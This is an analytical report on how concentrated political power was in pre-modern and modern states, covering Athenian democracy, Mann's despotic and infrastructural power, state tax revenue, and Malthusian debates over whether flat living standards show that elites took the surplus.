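Villages make up much of Stasavage's sample, and states may have been different. Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher scored 30 pre-modern states from around the world for *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States*. They looked at where each ruler's revenue came from, what public goods the state provided, how its officials were organised, and whether anyone could hold the ruler to account. Their theory, which they also set out in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, is that rulers who depend on taxpayers have to bargain with them, and so should provide more public goods and accept more limits on their power.

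The results supported most of the theory. States that relied on taxpayers tended to have more collective government, while rulers with their own sources of income tended to keep power to themselves. The evidence was less clear on whether anyone controlled the ruler's behaviour, which is the most relevant point for this report. A ruler who needs his subjects' taxes may build roads and store grain for them without letting them take part in his decisions.

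The word "collective" is easy to misread. *Food, markets, and governance* (Blanton and Feinman, 2025) traces the growth of collective institutions in England, Athens and Han China. Han China may well have served its subjects better than many kingdoms did, but they could not vote on the emperor's decisions. *Collective Action in State Building, Past and Present* (Blanton, 2017) compares Blanton's sample of pre-modern states with modern ones and finds roughly similar proportions of collective and autocratic governments. That result would be startling if "collective" meant that people could remove their leaders, but it is less surprising if the term also covers good administration.

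Feinman and colleagues come closer to measuring who held power. They compared their index of autocracy, which runs from 0 to 6, with other features of their 40 cases. The table gives the share of the index's variation that each feature accounts for on its own.

| Feature | Share of variation in autocracy |
|---|---|
| Public ritual centred on spectacle and the ruler | 59% |
| Revenue from sources other than the local population | 54% |
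| Officials who owed their posts to the ruler or to kinship | 53% |
| Unequal burials and access to valuable goods | 37% |
| Number of levels in the hierarchy | 17% |
| Population | 11% |
| Time since farming began in the region | 5% |

The top figure is less impressive than it looks because the scores for spectacle and autocracy partly measure the same thing. A ritual counts as spectacle if the ruler is its central figure or claims to be a god, while monuments to the ruler count towards autocracy. The same overlap applies to officials whom the ruler picks.

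The finding about revenue is more informative, because having a royal silver mine is clearly different from lacking councils. The Independent Media Institute's *Vicious Cycles* (2026) explains the likely reason. Farmers and merchants who pay for the government can bargain over what they get in return, but they lose this leverage if the ruler can live off mines, slave estates, trade routes or plunder. Autocrats may also find it easier to seize mines and estates, so the influence could run in both directions. The same experts coded revenue and government for each case, and seven of the 40 cases are Rome at different dates, so the link is probably less certain than the statistics suggest.

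The low figures matter more for the claim that concentrated power was normal. If farming or large populations had made autocracy nearly inevitable, they should explain much more of the variation. Feinman and colleagues also found no consistent difference between Europe, Asia and the Americas. Besides Athens and the Roman Republic, the relatively collective cases include Tlaxcala, the Iroquois, the Zuni, Teotihuacan, Monte Albán in southern Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley. The score for Mohenjo-daro deserves much less confidence than the one for Athens because the evidence for it, as for some of the other cases, is mostly architectural.

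### Who governed Athens

Athens is the best-documented case, and its citizens shared power to a degree that few states have matched. In the fourth century BCE, the assembly met about 40 times a year, and any adult male citizen could attend, speak and vote. It decided on war, treaties and public spending. A council of 500 prepared the assembly's agenda. The Athenians chose the councillors by lot for one year from citizens over 30, and nobody could serve more than twice. They also drew large juries by lot from ordinary citizens, though they elected their generals. Pay for jury service, and later for attending the assembly, helped poorer men take part.

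These rules involved a large share of the citizens in government. There were about 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century, and over 30 years the council alone had 15,000 places to fill. Some important votes required 6,000 men to be present, about a fifth of the adult male citizens.

Most residents had no part in this. From 451 BCE, a man normally needed two Athenian parents to be a citizen. Women from citizen families could serve as priestesses but could not vote. Resident foreigners, called metics, paid a special tax and served in the army, but neither they nor slaves could attend the assembly.

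Historians often put the population at 250,000 to 300,000, with about 100,000 people in citizen families. A census late in the century reportedly counted 10,000 metics, probably only the men. If metic families were as large as citizen families, there were about 33,000 metics in all. The same census gave 400,000 slaves, a figure most historians reject as far too high. The table below counts the rest of the population as slaves.

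| Group | Rough number | Share of residents | Part in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult male citizens | 30,000 | 10–12% | Assembly, council, juries and offices |
| Women and children of citizen families | 70,000 | 23–28% | None, apart from priesthoods |
| Metics and their families | 33,000 | 11–13% | None |
| Slaves | 117,000–167,000 | 47–56% | None |

The number of metics is little better than a guess, and the estimate for slaves depends on it. The estimate for the share of voters is more reliable. That share may have been higher in the middle of the fifth century, when there were perhaps 60,000 adult male citizens. Since children can't vote in modern democracies either, it is fairer to measure voters as a share of adults. If 60% of residents were adults, voters made up between 17% and 20% of adults.

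Athens excluded four-fifths of adults from voting, so its electorate was narrow by modern standards, but it was very wide compared with those of most states before 1800. In 1780, about 214,000 people in England and Wales could vote, less than 3% of the population. They only chose members of one house of parliament, while Athenian voters decided policy themselves.

Many Athenian voters were small farmers and craftsmen, and some were rowers in the fleet, so Athens was not ruled by a small armed elite that lived off everyone else. But a large minority can also dominate a majority, and it probably made little difference to a slave in the silver mines whether his owner voted in an assembly or obeyed a king.

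### Size, duration and exclusion

Someone who thinks concentrated power was normal can accept all of these cases but object that they were small, did not last, and depended on the people they excluded. Each objection is partly right.

Stasavage holds that early democracy was most common in small communities, because people had to travel to councils in person and keep an eye on anyone they sent. Feinman and colleagues, including Stasavage, found that larger states were somewhat more autocratic, but they call the link with population very weak. These findings are compatible because Stasavage compares villages with kingdoms, while the later study compares states and cities with one another, which leaves out many of the smallest communities. The Roman Republic shows that a state could govern millions while its leading families shared power. But it was an exception among large states, which is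 why the headcount in the previous section favours the view that concentrated power was the norm.

The claim that shared government was short-lived is weaker. Democracy in Athens lasted from about 508 to 322 BCE, with two brief interruptions, and the Roman Republic lasted nearly five centuries. Feinman and colleagues believe that Teotihuacan had relatively collective government for centuries and Monte Albán for more than a thousand years. Even if they are wrong about both cities, Athens and Rome outlasted many royal dynasties. Athens had its democracy for longer than any country has yet had universal suffrage.

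Historians disagree about whether shared government in Greece depended on slavery. In *Was Greek Civilization Based on Slave Labour?* (1959), the historian Moses Finley argued that freedom and slavery advanced together there, because the rich bought slaves where citizens were too free to be forced to work for them. Ellen Meiksins Wood replied in *Peasant-Citizen and Slave* (1988) that most Athenian citizens worked for a living and that slaves were concentrated in households and mines, so farming depended mainly on free labour. If Finley is right, power over citizens became less concentrated partly because the rich gained more power over slaves. On either view, slavery can't be what set Athens apart, because many kingdoms had slaves too. Athens also fits the theory about revenue poorly, because income from sources like its slave-worked mines and its allies' tribute usually goes with autocracy.

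Councils also did little for equality in the wider society. Among the 186 societies in Stasavage's sample, 63% of those without central government had no social strata, compared with 13% of those with it. Having a council made much less difference. The measure is crude, because it counts a society as stratified if its members had many different occupations, but it suggests that stratification depended more on whether a society had a central government than on the form of that government.

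Almost all states excluded women from politics, whether kings or assemblies ruled. No country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Women had more influence in some smaller societies, such as the Huron and the Iroquois, though even there they mostly influenced the councils from outside. Across the sample, women had a smaller political role in the village than in the household, and a smaller one still in the central state.

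## The case that modern states hold more power than ancient rulers did

An ancient emperor could make decisions without consulting anyone, but they weren't always carried out. An order could take a month to reach a province, where local landowners might ignore it. Some writers therefore hold that state power grew most with industry, and that a Roman emperor was weak compared with an elected government today.

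### Two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) makes the distinction behind this view, between despotic power (deciding without consulting anyone) and infrastructural power (getting decisions carried out). Mann illustrates both with the Queen of Hearts, whom he calls the Red Queen, shouting "off with his head". She could have anyone within reach killed, but had trouble getting at people once they were out of her sight.

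The Roman emperor Claudius had great despotic power. According to his biographer Suetonius, he executed 35 senators and more than 300 knights, the rank below senators. An American president can't lawfully execute a senator. But the American government knows what most workers earn, withholds tax from their wages, and can send police to almost any address within a day. Claudius could do none of this to a farmer in Syria. Ancient governments sometimes counted their subjects, as the Han did in 2 CE and the Romans did in Egypt every fourteen years, but they depended on local people to do the counting, and the lists were soon out of date.

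Mann combines the two kinds of power into four types of state. He calls these ideal types, which real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

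In Mann's account, infrastructural power has grown over thousands of years and rose sharply with industrialization. Writing, coinage, standard weights and better roads added to it. Despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend, and Mann finds non-despotic states in early Mesopotamia, Phoenicia, Greece and medieval Europe. This is compatible with Garfinkel's claim that such states were rare, because Mann says only that they existed in every period.

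Mann thinks all states with high infrastructural power, including democracies, are strong against individuals and marginal groups. He thinks democracies are weak only against dominant groups, such as the owners of large businesses. An official in a democracy can refuse someone a pension or even citizenship, but can't seize a major company on a whim.

### Distance

Ancient rulers had trouble moving armies, messages and officials. Mann estimates that in the Near Eastern empires before Alexander the Great, an army could march at most 60 to 75 miles without new supplies. Alexander and the Romans may have stretched this to nearly 100 miles, which remained the limit until the eighteenth century. To go further, a commander had to stop and resupply or bargain with local allies for food. Rulers needed local allies even more for routine control of places where their main army wasn't stationed, so emperors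 governed through local notables.

Roman imperial couriers usually covered about 50 miles a day, although urgent news could travel two or three times as fast. At the usual speed, an order to a governor 1,500 miles away took a month to arrive, and his answer took another month. By the late nineteenth century, governments could telegraph most of their provinces within hours.

Rome also had few senior officials. The historian Keith Hopkins counted about 150 outside the capital in the second century, or one for every 350,000 to 400,000 people. He estimated that southern China in the twelfth century had one for every 15,000, more than twenty times as many relative to population. Federal, state and local governments in the United States employ about one resident in 15. This comparison exaggerates the change, because many of those employees are teachers and Hopkins left out Rome's soldiers, clerks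 and imperial slaves. But the Internal Revenue Service alone has roughly one employee for every 4,000 to 5,000 residents.

A ruler who couldn't supervise a province could still devastate it. Mann distinguishes the small area along the roads where an army can control daily life from the much larger area it can punish. When Judaea rebelled in 66 CE, Rome took four years to recapture Jerusalem, but then destroyed it. Other provinces had good reason to keep sending tribute even if they rarely saw a Roman official. Infrastructural weakness therefore left people freer to run their daily affairs than to rebel.

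### How much rulers collected

Tax revenue is the best available numerical measure of infrastructural power. *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) estimates that Rome's total income in the mid-second century was 17 to 19 billion sesterces a year, of which the imperial government spent about 900 million, or roughly 5%. *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010) compares more than forty surviving Ottoman budgets with the revenues of nine European states.

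| State and period | Revenue as a share of output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest European states, twelfth century | Under 2% | Mann |
| Rome, second century | About 5% | Scheidel and Friesen |
| Ottoman Empire, 1500s to 1700s, cash only | Under 4% | Karaman and Pamuk |
| Ottoman Empire, including cavalry service | Under 6% | Karaman and Pamuk |
| Most European states, sixteenth century | Under 5% | Karaman and Pamuk |
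| Most European states, 1780s | 5–10% | Karaman and Pamuk |
| Britain and the Netherlands, 1780s | Over 10% | Karaman and Pamuk |
| OECD countries today, average | About a third | OECD |

Official revenue under China's Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1911, is usually estimated at about 5% of output or less, although some historians think the Song dynasty collected 10% or more in the eleventh century.

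The modern figure includes local taxes and social insurance, while the older ones mostly cover central governments. Adding city budgets would raise the Roman figure somewhat, but it would still be far below a third.

The older percentages are rough because nobody at the time measured output. Scheidel and Friesen call their reconstruction "controlled conjecture". Even so, lowering their estimate of the economy's size would not easily raise the Roman share to 10%. Halving it would leave an average income equal to about 340 kilograms of wheat per person, close to the bare minimum for survival, with nothing left over for the rich. The share could be badly wrong, however, if they have underestimated the budget. Scheidel (2022) defends such estimates in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, arguing that comparison with other societies limits how wrong the guesses can be.

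Historians know much more about Ottoman wages than about Ottoman output, so wages provide a check on the Ottoman figures. Karaman and Pamuk found that the central government's yearly cash revenue per person never exceeded three days' pay for an unskilled building worker in Istanbul, and was usually less than two.

A high tax share indicates how much a modern state can do, but it isn't proof that only a few people control that state. Denmark collects more than 40% of its output in taxes, yet its voters can remove the government, and they get much of the money back as schools, health care and pensions.

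### Why an absolute ruler might collect little

Mann treats despotic and infrastructural power as independent, at least in principle. Ma and Rubin argue in *The Paradox of Power* (2018) that too much despotic power can keep a state's infrastructural power low. Their main case is Qing China, where the emperor faced no constitutional limits but collected less tax than the leading states of western Europe.

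They explain this with a model of a ruler and an official who collects taxes for him. The ruler sets the tax and the official's pay, and decides whether to monitor how much the official really takes. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise to leave the official's income alone, because nothing stops him from seizing whatever he can see. The official will therefore work only if he can hide some of his income. So the ruler asks for little tax, pays low wages, avoids looking closely, and tolerates illegal levies on the peasants. In much of the model, he chooses not to monitor even when monitoring costs nothing. A ruler bound by law can promise a secure salary, so he has more to gain from good records.

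A reform by the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1723 to 1735, is a reasonably good example. He legalised the extra charges that local officials had been collecting and used part of the money to raise their pay, with a supplement called "honesty-nourishing silver". This worked for a while, but higher officials could now see the money on the books, and under the next emperor they increasingly took it for other purposes. Local officials went back to illegal levies, and some even resisted a rise in salary.

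Distance is a simpler explanation. Karaman and Pamuk found that small, urban states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic collected more revenue per person than large territorial states, where money had to travel a long way and farms were hard to monitor. China was larger and more rural than any state in western Europe, so it might have collected little even with a constitution.

Limits on rulers didn't always help states raise revenue, either. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, a follow-up paper by Karaman and Pamuk, finds no conclusive evidence that representative governments raised more revenue than authoritarian ones. Under the pressure of war, representative governments did better in urban, commercial economies and authoritarian governments did better in rural ones. This counts against a general theory that absolute rulers tax badly. It may count less against applying that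 theory to Qing China, which had no neighbour of comparable strength for most of the eighteenth century and so had less need to tax heavily.

### Weak rulers and strong landowners

Someone who thinks concentrated power was normal can accept all these low figures and reply that a peasant who paid little to the king may have paid a great deal to someone else, such as the local landowner. Ottoman records support this objection. By one estimate that Karaman and Pamuk cite, the central treasury received 46% of what taxpayers paid in 1527–28, but only 25% in 1661–62. If the treasury's cash was at most 4% of output, taxpayers' recorded payments were at most about 9% of output in the 1520s and 16% in the 1660s. In the eighteenth century, about two-thirds of the revenue left after expenses went to financiers, high officials and tax farmers, who had bought the right to collect a tax and keep part of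 it. Provincial notables also collected illegal payments that nobody recorded.

Scheidel and Friesen estimate that in Rome, an elite of 1.2 to 1.7% of households took roughly 16 to 29% of all income. That is three to six times the share the imperial government spent.

Mann's historical account helps explain how weak rulers and strong landowners coexisted. Conquering rulers gave land, offices and the right to collect taxes to their generals and governors, who gradually turned these into private property. Despotic states thus created many of the great landowners who later escaped their control. *States, Ancient and Modern* (Mann 1977) had argued that pre-industrial states were substantially independent of the class structure, but by 1984 Mann thought that this independence had generally been limited and precarious.

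The low revenue of ancient states is therefore good evidence that emperors were weak, but it does very little to show that villagers were free. Power was still less concentrated across the whole state than within a single village, because the landowning families competed with one another. The Ottoman government encouraged these rivalries and sometimes executed a notable and took his estates. The notables had their own troops and could often stop the government from raising more revenue, but they had no organisation that could run the whole empire. A modern finance ministry can change the taxes of every household in the country, which neither the sultan nor the notables could do.

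### Getting away from the state

The anthropologist James C. Scott argues that many people escaped landlords and kings altogether. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is about the highlands from Vietnam to north-eastern India, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres. Scott thinks many of the hill peoples descend from people who fled the valley kingdoms to avoid taxes, forced labour and conscription.

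Much of Scott's evidence is about farming. Valley kings wanted their subjects to grow rice in permanent fields near the capital, where it ripened at a predictable time and tax collectors could easily find it. Hill farmers often moved their fields and grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground for a year or more, so a collector would have to dig it up himself. They also lived in small, scattered groups with few permanent leaders. Scott suggests they adopted some of these habits to make themselves hard to govern.

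Marshes offered similar protection. Escaped slaves lived for generations in the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina. In Roman Egypt, so many farmers fled their tax debts that officials had a word for it, *anachoresis*.

The historian Victor Lieberman objected in 2010 that people in the interior of Borneo lived much the same way, though they had no powerful lowland state to flee. If so, the hill peoples may have scattered and moved their fields because that suited steep land and poor soil. Other critics point out that hill peoples traded constantly with the valleys and some had chiefs or small states. Few hill peoples left written records, so Scott has to infer their motives from how they lived.

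The critics have a good case against flight as a general explanation of hill societies, but they don't deny that people fled. The many laws rulers passed against runaways are evidence that they did. It is much harder to say how many succeeded. People who left gave up a house, a field and often relatives, and slave raiders from the valleys also went into the hills. Flight probably limited how badly a ruler near empty land could treat his subjects, but did little for those who stayed.

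Scott says his argument no longer works for the period after about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones gave states access to the hills. Iraq's marshes are an extreme example. After rebels took refuge there in 1991, Saddam Hussein's government built dams and canals that dried out about 90% of the marshland within a decade. Ancient kings had fought people in those marshes for centuries but could not drain the marshes.

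### The Soviet Union and China

Stalin and Mao combined the despotic power of an emperor with much more infrastructural power than any emperor had. Mann writes that the Soviet Union could control its provincial agents in a way that was "flatly impossible for any previous state". He adds that Soviet dissenters couldn't evade the state as dissenters in farming societies had.

Stalin's government began forcing peasants onto collective farms on a large scale in 1929, and by 1937 more than nine-tenths of peasant households belonged to one. The farms had to deliver grain to the state before their members could eat. During the famine of 1932–33, which killed at least five million people, police turned back starving villagers who tried to leave Ukraine and the Kuban region. The government also introduced internal passports, which most peasants didn't receive. In July 1937 Moscow sent each region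 quotas of people to shoot and to send to camps. Stalin could therefore have people killed in towns he knew nothing about, whereas Claudius killed people he could see or at least had heard of. Regional officials asked for larger quotas, and police records list about 680,000 executions in two years.

Mao's government organized more than 120 million rural households into about 26,000 communes within a few months in 1958. Many communes abolished private kitchens and fed people in canteens, where local leaders could refuse food to anyone who disobeyed. A Qing magistrate was often responsible for a couple of hundred thousand people and could not have controlled their meals.

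But Mao's government was bad at finding out what was happening. Local officials, afraid of seeming disloyal, reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes in 1958, when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state took grain as if the reports were true, and between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed. The emperor Ma and Rubin describe had a similar problem, since officials hide things from a ruler who can destroy them. Mann thinks both the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany probably lost some infrastructural power by being so despotic, and notes that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

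It's also unclear how much of this control depended on industry. China in 1958 was still overwhelmingly rural, and Mao relied on a party with members in almost every village. Railways, telephones and radio helped the party act quickly, but its disciplined organisation mattered at least as much. Industrial democracies had the same technology and didn't use it this way. The two cases are strong evidence that a state can concentrate power far more than Rome did, but only weak evidence that industry makes states more likely to do so.

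### The largest state's share of the world

The result is different for the world as a whole. Milanovic (2017), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, cites population estimates that would give the Roman Empire between 17% and 30% of humanity at the start of the first century. Qing China had a larger share, more than a third, around 1800, and Maddison estimates that it produced about 33% of the world's output in 1820.

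No state today has as large a share of the world's people or output as the largest state had two centuries ago. India has the most people, with about 18% of the total. The United States produces about 26% of world output at market exchange rates. After adjusting for differences in prices, China has the largest economy, with a little under 20% of world output.

Shares of population and output don't measure how far away a state can use force. Rome and Han China, even at the height of their power, could not seriously harm each other. The United States and Russia now own nearly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, and either could destroy cities on any continent within an hour. But Mann's distinction between punishing a place and governing it also applies here. He observes that the superpowers could install friendly governments abroad but couldn't get them to follow instructions closely. Britain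 sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. In Mann's view, it could have done so again but could not give the islands a political future.

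## Whether flat living standards show that elites took the surplus

Few farming societies left tax records as good as the Ottoman ones, so historians know little about what most rulers and landowners collected. They know somewhat more about how ordinary people lived. Most people seem to have been very poor until about 1800, even though farming, building and shipping had improved a great deal by then. If thousands of years of better techniques left most people as poor as before, an elite may have taken the gains.

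That suspicion is reasonable only if living standards really were flat and if nothing else explains the flatness better.

### Six measures over three thousand years

Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), charted six measures of human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, average income, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (as a stand-in for technology) and the share of people living in democracies. All six improved sharply soon after 1800, and earlier changes look tiny by comparison. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and then rose by about 36. In Brad DeLong's 1998 estimates, average world income stayed between 90 and 200 dollars a year until 1800 and reached 6,539 dollars in 2000.

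The charts are good evidence that the later change was enormous, but much weaker evidence that little happened before it. Muehlhauser drew smooth lines for life expectancy and poverty to match what historians generally believe. His line for democracy is at zero before 1800 because his source starts in that year, so even Athens doesn't appear. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of the West and the East. DeLong's early incomes are below the $300 that Milanovic and colleagues treat as bare subsistence, so they can't show how close people were to subsistence.

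Muehlhauser wanted to chart slavery too, since he thinks the share of people who are not enslaved is perhaps the best measure of political freedom. He collected regional estimates but never finished, and he changed his mind several times about what the chart would look like. Serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery in France by about 1200, for example, but slavery flourished in the Islamic world at the time, and many serfs were not much freer than slaves. His rough guess is that slavery was uncommon at the dawn of recorded history and spread until about 500 CE. It then held steady or declined somewhat until 1500, grew enormously with the international slave trade, and collapsed when the anti-slavery movement spread around the world.

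This is only a guess, but it matters because slavery is the closest measure of power over other people. If he is right, that power rose and fell a good deal during centuries when living standards hardly changed.

### Where the data run out

Besides child mortality, Karnofsky looked at height. Estimates for men before farming range from 1.60 to 1.68 metres, and those for later European men from about 1.64 to 1.69 metres. Height in Europe shows no trend from about the year 0 until industrialisation. Life expectancy is harder to estimate. Karnofsky found several papers arguing that we can say little about life expectancy in ancient Rome except that it was probably between 20 and 30 years.

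Incomes grew a little. In the series he uses, average income rose by less than 15% in all of history before 500 BCE and didn't grow over the next 1,500 years. It then rose by about 20% between 1000 and 1300 and another 20% by 1700. Some of the early gains were larger houses and better tools and ornaments, but he doubts that the gains did much for health or nutrition.

Karnofsky calls the time between the start of farming and 1300 the "mystery period" because he found so little data on it. His summary table marks eight of 16 aspects of life as "unknown", including mental health, friendship and how people spent their time. On the website Our World in Data, he found only six relevant indicators that start before 1300. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he warns that a line without wiggles on his chart means missing data rather than a constant quality of life.

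The gap in the evidence on time use is a particular problem because many lords took their due in labour. A serf who worked three days a week on his lord's fields could be as tall as a free farmer who rested on those days, and we could learn little about the difference from his skeleton.

### Growth in England and Holland

Some economic historians deny that incomes were flat everywhere. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated what England's farms, industry and services produced each year from the thirteenth century onwards. Their book *British economic growth, 1270–1870* reports that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. For farms, they used the accounts of medieval manors and, for later periods, lists of what farmers owned when they died and then farmers' own account books.

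Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports that just before the Black Death, England and the Netherlands both had average incomes of around 800 dollars in 1990 prices, well below those of Italy and Spain. By the middle of the nineteenth century, both had reached about 3,000 dollars and were far ahead of them. England's growth was slow, at 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700. But incomes in England and the Netherlands tended to stay at their new level after each burst of growth, while those in Italy and Spain fell back.

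Gregory Clark, an economic historian who thinks English incomes stagnated, disputes these figures. The English estimates depend on farm output having risen fourfold between 1270 and 1870. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark (2018) tested that rise in four ways. For instance, he asked whether medieval farms producing as little as the estimates imply would have had enough harvest work for everyone, and whether people could have worked as few days a year as the estimates imply. He concluded that farm output grew much less.

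Much of the disagreement is about the length of the working year. Daily wages bought about as much at the end of the period as at the beginning, although they rose and fell in between. Clark assumes that people worked the same number of days throughout, so his estimate of income follows the daily wage. Broadberry replies that they worked more and more days after the Black Death, so their yearly income rose even though their daily wages didn't. He cites later research on yearly contracts that also finds a longer working year. His reply is fairly strong, but the growth is less impressive as an improvement in ordinary lives because people gave up free time for much of it.

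Broadberry's figures also show that average income reveals little about the poor. Before the Black Death, average income in England was twice the 400 dollars that Maddison treated as the minimum for a whole society, yet around 40% of the population lived at bare subsistence. Around 20% still did in the nineteenth century, when the average was nearly eight times the minimum.

### How population growth keeps people poor

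Even if ordinary people's living standards were flat in most places, population growth may have been the cause. Clark argues this in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), drawing on the English economist Thomas Malthus. His chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* assumes that birth rates rise as people become better off, that death rates fall as people become better off, and that people become poorer as their numbers grow. The last assumption holds because land is limited. One farmer with fifty acres can let cattle wander over the land. Each extra worker lets him farm more intensively, first with dairy cows, then grain, then vegetables, but adds less to the output than the worker before.

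Suppose a society like this invents a better plough. At first everyone eats better, so births exceed deaths and the population grows. As it grows, each family has less land and income falls. This continues until income returns to its old level, where births and deaths are equal again. The population is then larger but no richer than before the invention.

Subsistence, the income at which births equal deaths, depends only on what determines births and deaths, such as marriage customs and disease, not on farming technology. It can be well above what people physically need. England's population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, so by this definition wages were at subsistence in both years. But a farm labourer's daily wage would buy about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and only nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept him fit for work, though most labourers also had families to feed.

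This theory implies that war, disease and filth raise the living standards of survivors, while peace, hygiene and famine relief eventually lower them. A state that stored grain and kept order might therefore have poorer peasants than a violent and neglectful one. Someone who judged the two by how well their peasants ate could easily rank the worse government higher.

### Peasants with and without lords

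A simple example shows what happens when an elite takes part of the harvest. Suppose a district's output, in sacks of grain, is 100 times the square root of the number of peasants, so four times as many peasants produce only twice as much. Each peasant needs 10 sacks to subsist.

Without lords, the population settles at 100 peasants, who produce 1,000 sacks, or 10 each. With fewer people, each would have more than 10 and the population would grow, and with more people it would shrink.

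If lords then arrive and take half the harvest, the 100 peasants have only 5 sacks each, so deaths exceed births. As the population falls, each remaining peasant has more land and produces more. The decline stops at 25 peasants, who produce 500 sacks, give up 250 and live on 10 each. The table shows where the population settles when the lords take other shares.

| Share the lords take | Peasants | Total output | Lords' income | Income per peasant | Output per peasant |
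|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 64 | 800 | 160 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 500 | 250 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 200 | 160 | 10 | 50 |

The peasants end up with 10 sacks each in every row, so in the long run, when the lords take a larger share, there are fewer peasants but each has as much as before. The first generations do become poorer, which is why the population falls. Patient lords would take no more than half. At 80% they eventually collect no more than at 20%, because so few peasants are left, though a lord who cared only about this year's harvest might still take 80%.

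Power differs greatly between the first row and the third. The 250 sacks that the lords collect would feed one soldier or servant for every peasant, 25 in all, on the same rations as the peasants. The 100 free peasants have no lords, and they couldn't support such a force without falling below subsistence. A researcher who measured only the peasants' skeletons would find the two districts identical. So flat living standards among ordinary people can't show whether an elite took the surplus.

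Average income is a better clue, but unexpectedly, a higher average fits the claim that elites took the surplus. Output per peasant is twice as high in the district where lords take half as in the free district. An elite can take only what exceeds subsistence, so elites could have been rich only if average income was well above that level, even if most people lived at it.

### Whether elites could have kept incomes flat on their own

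In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, DeLong accepts half of Clark's account, that food and other necessities stayed near subsistence from 3000 BCE until almost 1900. His evidence is that the world's population grew by only 0.08% a year between 3000 BCE and 1500, from about 15 million to 500 million. He thinks a well-fed farming population would have grown by about 1.4% a year. Skeletons also suggest that poor nutrition made people about four inches shorter than they could have been. The skeletons are better evidence of hunger than the population figures, because disease or late marriage can also slow population growth.

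But DeLong denies that technology, luxuries, culture or methods of domination stood still. As in the example above, he estimates the level of technology by multiplying necessities per person by the square root of the population. By this measure, technology improved 12.5-fold between 3000 BCE and 1870. He also writes that since 3000 BCE new methods of domination have let an elite "gang" take a third of the crops and a third of the crafts. He doesn't derive this share from the flat living standards, and he says he isn't ready to put numbers on the value of luxuries, culture and domination.

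By his index, technology improved 12.5-fold. If the population had not grown, output per person would have risen by the same factor. To keep everyone else at their original income, an elite that began with nothing would have had to end up with 92% of output. That is far more than the third DeLong suggests, and the share would have had to rise with every new invention. The index is rough, but even half that improvement would require a share of 84%. Population growth must therefore explain most of the flatness, although elites may have taken a large and fairly steady share throughout.

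The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson complains in *The Malthus delusion* (2008) that Clark sometimes says average income rose while landowners kept the workers poor. If landowners were to blame, Persson argues, then people were not poor because they had too many children. But the example shows that Clark can hold both views, because lords can raise average income by reducing the population while births and deaths keep the peasants at 10 sacks.

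Persson's other objections are stronger. Clark's theory requires births and deaths to respond to income, but in his own English data births hardly responded and deaths, if anything, rose with income. Neither result was statistically significant. Persson also quotes a study by Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson of England between 1540 and 1870, which found that most long-term changes in births and deaths were unrelated to wages. If population responds only weakly to income, a rise in rents can keep peasants poor for centuries, and their poverty is better evidence that lords took the surplus.

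Persson also thinks Clark is wrong to treat technical progress as occasional. He and his colleague Peter Skott built a model in which techniques improve slowly but continuously. In the example above, if output from a given number of peasants grew by 0.1% a year, the population would have to grow by about 0.2% a year to cancel the gain. It would grow that fast only if peasants had somewhat more than 10 sacks each, so they would stay a little above subsistence for as long as progress lasted. Persson believes this model fits Italy and the Netherlands better than Clark's version.

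Persson cites the growth of towns as evidence that average incomes were above subsistence. Suppose the share of people living in towns rises from 5% to 20%, and townspeople go from twice to four times as rich as country people. On his assumptions about how much food people buy as they get richer, each farmer must then produce more than three times as much, or 2.2 times as much if the society imports a tenth of its food. The growth of towns is therefore good evidence that farmers produced a large surplus, but it doesn't show that they kept any of it, since lords spending their rents in town would also make towns grow.

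### Evidence that could reveal the elite's share

One test is to compare peasants in places with the same number of people per acre. If 25 free peasants farmed the district in the example, they would have 20 sacks each until their numbers grew. Under lords who took half, the same 25 would have 10 each. The land and tools would have to be equally good in both places, because poor soil or bad ploughs would also reduce both population and incomes. Disease is easier to rule out because it reduces the population but leaves the survivors better off. Peasants who were both poor and few, despite good land and tools, were therefore probably handing over much of what they grew.

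Changes in rents would be even more informative. If the lords gave up their half, each peasant's income would double at once from 10 sacks to 20, and the population would then grow from 25 to 100 and bring income back to 10. At DeLong's rate of 1.4% a year, a population takes about a century to quadruple, and it would take longer here because growth would slow as incomes fell. So the peasants would eat better for several generations, which historians could easily miss if they had figures only for every few hundred years. If rents had been close to zero, giving them up would have hardly improved peasants' incomes.

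Rents rarely changed without other conditions changing too. After the Black Death, for instance, workers were scarcer as well as better able to bargain. When English wages fell in the late sixteenth century, the population was growing and the climate was getting colder, and Persson says historians still don't fully understand the fall. The gap between rising average income and flat wages also has several possible causes. Broadberry cites a study of England between 1700 and 1820 that attributes most of that gap to people working more days, though higher food prices and a shift of income away from workers also mattered.

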